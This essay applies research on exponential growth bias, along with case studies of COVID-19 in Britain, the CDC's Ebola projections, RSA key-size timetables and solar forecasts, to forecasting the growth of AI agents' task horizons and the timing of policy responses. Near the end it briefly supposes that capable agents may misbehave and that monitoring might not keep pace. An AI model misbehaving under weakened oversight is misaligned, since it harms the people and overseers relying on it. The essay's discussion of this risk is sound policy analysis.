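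In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five consecutive years, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict by intuition what it would be five years later. The right answer was about 25,000. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) reports that in some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half of that, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth. Drawing the data as a curve didn't help. The index doubled about every eight months, much more slowly than the task horizon does now.

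The experiment has drawn two criticisms. The first, that the series isn't truly exponential, seems minor because each value is between 2.3 and 2.9 times the one before. The second is that pollution needn't keep growing exponentially, so some participants may have sensibly expected it to slow down. This objection is stronger and also applies to AI. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all real exponential processes face some limit. Someone who expects task horizons to level off therefore isn't necessarily making an arithmetic error. Teichman and Zamir reply that many later experiments, with other designs, found the same bias.

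The size of the error follows a fairly simple pattern. If a quantity really grows by a factor of $e^{b}$ each year, people extrapolate as if it grew by

$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the growth rate they take into account and $\alpha$ is a general willingness to name large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that for most people in the 1975 study $\beta$ was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. At the November rate, the task horizon grows about tenfold a year. Someone with a $\beta$ of 0.20 and an $\alpha$ of 1 would expect it to grow 1.6-fold, from 40 hours to about 63 hours instead of 400.

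Offering people money for accurate answers doesn't fix this, according to Teichman and Zamir, and advanced economics students make the same mistake to a lesser degree. People are also largely unaware of the mistake. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that participants strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were.

People misjudge exponential trends less when the data are presented differently. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series that shrank exponentially, such as one falling from 22,026 to 403 in four years, and about a quarter of the students extrapolated them correctly. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people and found that a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line, reduced the error. Both results suggest that it would help to report how many doublings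 remain before agents reach a danger horizon. On the current trend, that number falls by one every 3.6 months.

More frequent measurements may not help people foresee exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same growth as a series of three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers made predictions about three times as high as those who saw seven, probably because the jumps between numbers looked bigger. Each model that METR adds to its chart could therefore make growth feel slower, even though it improves the estimate.

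### Whether correcting the error changes minds

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They put the early numbers too high and the later ones too low, and underestimated the growth by 45.7% on average.

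In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. They made somewhat better guesses than people who hadn't read it, and were more supportive of social distancing.

In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number for four earlier dates, three days apart. Their final predictions were 173% higher than those of the other half, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly. In both the second and third studies, a difference in support this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

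Wagenaar and Sagaria had also asked for step-by-step predictions, without success. Lammers and colleagues probably succeeded because each of their steps was exactly one doubling, and most people can double a number even if they can't extend a curve. Someone briefing an official on a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months could use the same kind of steps, going from 40 hours to 80, then 160, then 320 in less than 11 months.

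However, these were survey opinions about a disease already in the news. Teichman and Zamir blame the bias for late government responses to the pandemic and climate change. They recommend that governments rely on models and structured procedures instead of intuition, but Britain's experience shows that good advice may not be enough.

### COVID-19 in Britain

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that by 13 March 2020 it was clear that Britain had several times more cases than estimated and that the government's approach risked overwhelming hospitals. The government advised people to isolate and keep their distance on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. In modelling it relied on, that would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of first-wave deaths.

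Britain went from clear evidence to a national lockdown in ten days, which is extremely fast for a government. But if cases there were doubling every three days, as Lammers and colleagues told their participants they were in almost all countries, they doubled 3.3 times in those ten days. The task horizon doubled just as many times in the period California's SB 53 took to become law.

At that rate, cases would multiply about fivefold in a week, but the modelled saving is closer to one doubling, presumably because the advice of 16 March had already slowed the spread. The inquiry thinks the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if such measures had come sooner. Firstpost reports that the inquiry's chair called February a "lost month". In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* statement, the chair also criticised all four UK governments for failing to anticipate or plan for a lockdown,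 which they then had to devise while cases were multiplying.

This episode is the best argument for preparing a response before anyone is sure it will be needed. It is weaker evidence that officials misunderstood exponential growth, because the estimate of existing cases was wrong and would have misled even someone who extrapolated perfectly. An out-of-date estimate of agents' task horizons would mislead forecasters in a similar way.

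### Ebola and the 1.4 million cases that never happened

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the best-known warning about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The paper estimated that without further measures the two countries would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones.

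In September 2014, the CDC projected that without further intervention, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million cases after correcting for underreporting. By 22 July 2015, six months after that date, they had only 23,922, according to the totals in *Burden of Ebola virus disease by country during the 2014–2015 outbreak*. The fair comparison is with the 550,000, since neither figure includes unreported cases, though people often use the 1.4 million. The projection was 23 times too high, so about four and a half of the roughly seven doublings it assumed didn't happen.

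The CDC's explanation was that people had heeded the warning. Its projection described what would happen if nobody did more, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote at the time that the higher figures would become very unlikely as new measures took effect. The CDC's *Questions and Answers* (January 2015) credited new treatment units, home care kits, education and changes in behaviour.

The timing makes this hard to accept for Liberia. Confirmed cases there peaked in the week of 1 to 7 September, according to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, and the CDC didn't publish its projection until 26 September. Confirmed cases are an imperfect guide because overstretched laboratories can miss a rise. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic* estimated that transmission in Liberia fell below the level needed for growth only from mid-October, but it compared periods of many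 weeks, so it couldn't date the turn precisely. The most likely explanation is that Liberians had already begun to change their behaviour and that earlier aid had helped. Cases in Sierra Leone peaked in the last week of November, so measures taken after the warning could have made much more difference there.

The peak of Liberia's Ebola epidemic was hard to see as it happened. On 2 September, *Estimating the Reproduction Number of Ebola Virus (EBOV) During the 2014 Outbreak* (Althaus, 2014) found no sign that transmission in Liberia had slowed by the end of August. In November, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen et al., 2014) reported that different models gave different answers. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp et al., 2014), which described the decline in the county around Liberia's capital, came out the next day, about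 11 weeks after the national peak.

The long-range projection was therefore partly wrong for reasons unrelated to the warning. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that a limit of about three months might be more appropriate for such projections. Their model did well over the short term. Its projections about two weeks ahead were 9% too high for Liberia and 8% too low for Sierra Leone.

The warning was also useful apart from its 1.4 million figure, because it gave officials a target of treating or safely isolating about 70% of patients and estimated the effect of delay. In one scenario, new cases peaked at 1,335 a day if treatment began expanding on 23 September and at 4,178 if it began 30 days later. A forecast of task horizons could likewise give one date for crossing a threshold if nothing changes and another for each measure under discussion. Otherwise, if governments slow AI development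 and the forecast date passes without a crossing, critics will be able to cite that as proof that the danger was never real.

### Encryption keys

Cryptographers have handled an exponential trend much more calmly. An encryption key protects data as long as an attacker can't afford enough computing power to break it, and computing power gets cheaper every year. In 2001 Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, used this trend to draw up a timetable of key sizes that ran to 2050.

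They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. They then needed a standard for "secure", and chose the protection that DES, an American encryption standard with a 56-bit key, had given businesses in 1982. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so for ordinary secret-key encryption the length needed in year $y$ is

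$$56 + (y - 1982)\left(\frac{12}{18} + \frac{1}{10}\right)$$

bits. This comes to 86 bits for 2020, after rounding up.

RSA, a widely used public-key system, needs much longer keys because mathematicians keep finding faster ways to break it. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that these methods would become twice as effective every 18 months. Combined with cheaper computing and bigger budgets, that doubles an attacker's strength about every 8.4 months, not much slower than METR's original seven-month trend. Yet Lenstra and Verheul's recommended RSA key length only about doubled, from 952 bits in 2000 to 1,881 in 2020, which was enough to offset a roughly 400-million-fold increase in attackers' strength.

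They also wrote that unpublished work was probably many years ahead of published attacks, and refused to treat the published attacks as the limit of what attackers could do. An evaluator who adds a margin for unreleased models follows the same reasoning.

By their standard, 1,024-bit RSA keys were long enough only until 2001. But NIST, the US standards agency, first planned to retire them for government use by the end of 2010, then allowed them for signatures until the end of 2013. The delay did no obvious harm, because the plan had a large margin. In 2020 the longest RSA key that anyone had publicly broken was 829 bits.

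The timetable protected only against the trends it included. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a system far weaker than expected. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Nobody could have predicted these findings from trends in computing power. But replacement standards had already been developed to resist quantum computers, and both companies brought their own switch to them forward to the first half of 2027.

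### Solar power and processor speeds

Forecasters can also watch a trend closely for years and still project it badly. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, a doubling about every six years. The world passed that level in 2016, after doubling about every two years. The agency raised its starting figures as panels spread, but for years it kept projecting that annual installations would roughly level off, so its projected growth stayed too low.

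The agency said its scenarios showed the results of particular government policies and weren't forecasts. The CDC could say the same about Ebola, but its numbers were too high because new measures shrank the epidemic, while the agency's were too low because subsidies and cheaper manufacturing increased solar power. In both cases, readers who took a conditional scenario for a prediction were badly misled. Underestimating solar power did less harm in the short run, because nobody had to stop it at a particular level. It mainly left governments with poor plans for electricity grids and investment.

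It can also be a mistake to assume that an exponential trend will continue. The clock speed of Intel's desktop processors rose from 450 megahertz in 1998 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. At that pace, it would have passed 100 gigahertz by 2014. Instead, the chips became too hot, Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since.

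This didn't invalidate Lenstra and Verheul's timetable, because they had tied it to the computing power a dollar buys, which manufacturers kept increasing by putting several processors on each chip. Task horizons could likewise keep growing after developers run out of room to expand reinforcement learning, if they find another way to improve agents.

### What made a warning usable

The table compares the task horizon with earlier trends that people wanted to stop or withstand. For Ebola, the response time is the 90 days that the CDC's scenario allowed for getting 70% of patients into treatment units. For cryptographic keys, it is the time from NIST's 2005 guidance to the end of 2013.

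| Trend | Doubling time | Response, in doublings | Harmful level | Measure | Who decided |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | about 3 days | 3.3 | hospital capacity | lockdown, not planned | four governments |
| Ebola | about 20 days | 4.5 | any sustained growth | isolation, too few beds | several governments and agencies |
| RSA keys | 8.4 months | 11 | affordable cost of an attack | longer keys, ready | standards agencies |
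| Task horizon | 3.6 months | 3.3 for SB 53 | disputed | partly ready | no single body |

All of these trends doubled faster than institutions responded, and the outcome depended on how many doublings remained when people began to respond. Replacing RSA keys took the most doublings but was still the clearest success, because cryptographers started with many to spare and could gain more by lengthening the key. British ministers had almost none left by 13 March.

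Cryptographers could start early because they knew the harmful level and could calculate backwards from it. Having a response ready also mattered, but only when somebody had the authority to use it. NIST could set a date for American government systems, and suppliers generally followed. British ministers had the authority but no plan, which suggests that authority is of limited use without a prepared response.

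AI policy is weakest at identifying which task horizon would be dangerous. If lawmakers started on a bill when agents could do tasks that take a person a work week, and it took as long as SB 53, the law would come too late for a danger threshold of a work month but in time for one of a work year. Officials could still prepare for the shorter horizon, as cryptographers did by choosing deliberately cautious assumptions.

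### Harm and ability

The most serious weakness of the comparison with epidemics is that case counts measure harm, while task horizons measure ability. Every additional case is a sick person, so officials don't need a theory to know that more cases are worse, but an agent's horizon can double without anyone being hurt. Counts of AI incidents are closer to case counts, but much less reliable.

Late action also helps more in an epidemic than in AI development. A lockdown that comes a week late still prevents infections, and Sierra Leone's Ebola epidemic ended even though it peaked almost three months after Liberia's. AI abilities don't decline in the same way once development slows. A company can withdraw a model from use, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded.

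Encryption key lengths are a better match, because they are also based on what an attacker could do rather than on damage already done. But a slightly longer key cancels a huge increase in the attacker's power, and nobody has a comparable safeguard against capable agents. Closer monitoring might catch more misbehaviour, but no one has shown that a small, fixed addition to monitoring offsets each doubling of the horizon.

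People also react differently to AI progress than to an epidemic. In Liberia, fear of Ebola probably led people to avoid infection, which slowed the epidemic before outside help had fully arrived. People who notice AI's progress may well speed it up, because longer task horizons make agents more useful, so customers buy more of them and investors pay for bigger models. Solar power grew in a similar way, with each success helping to finance further growth.
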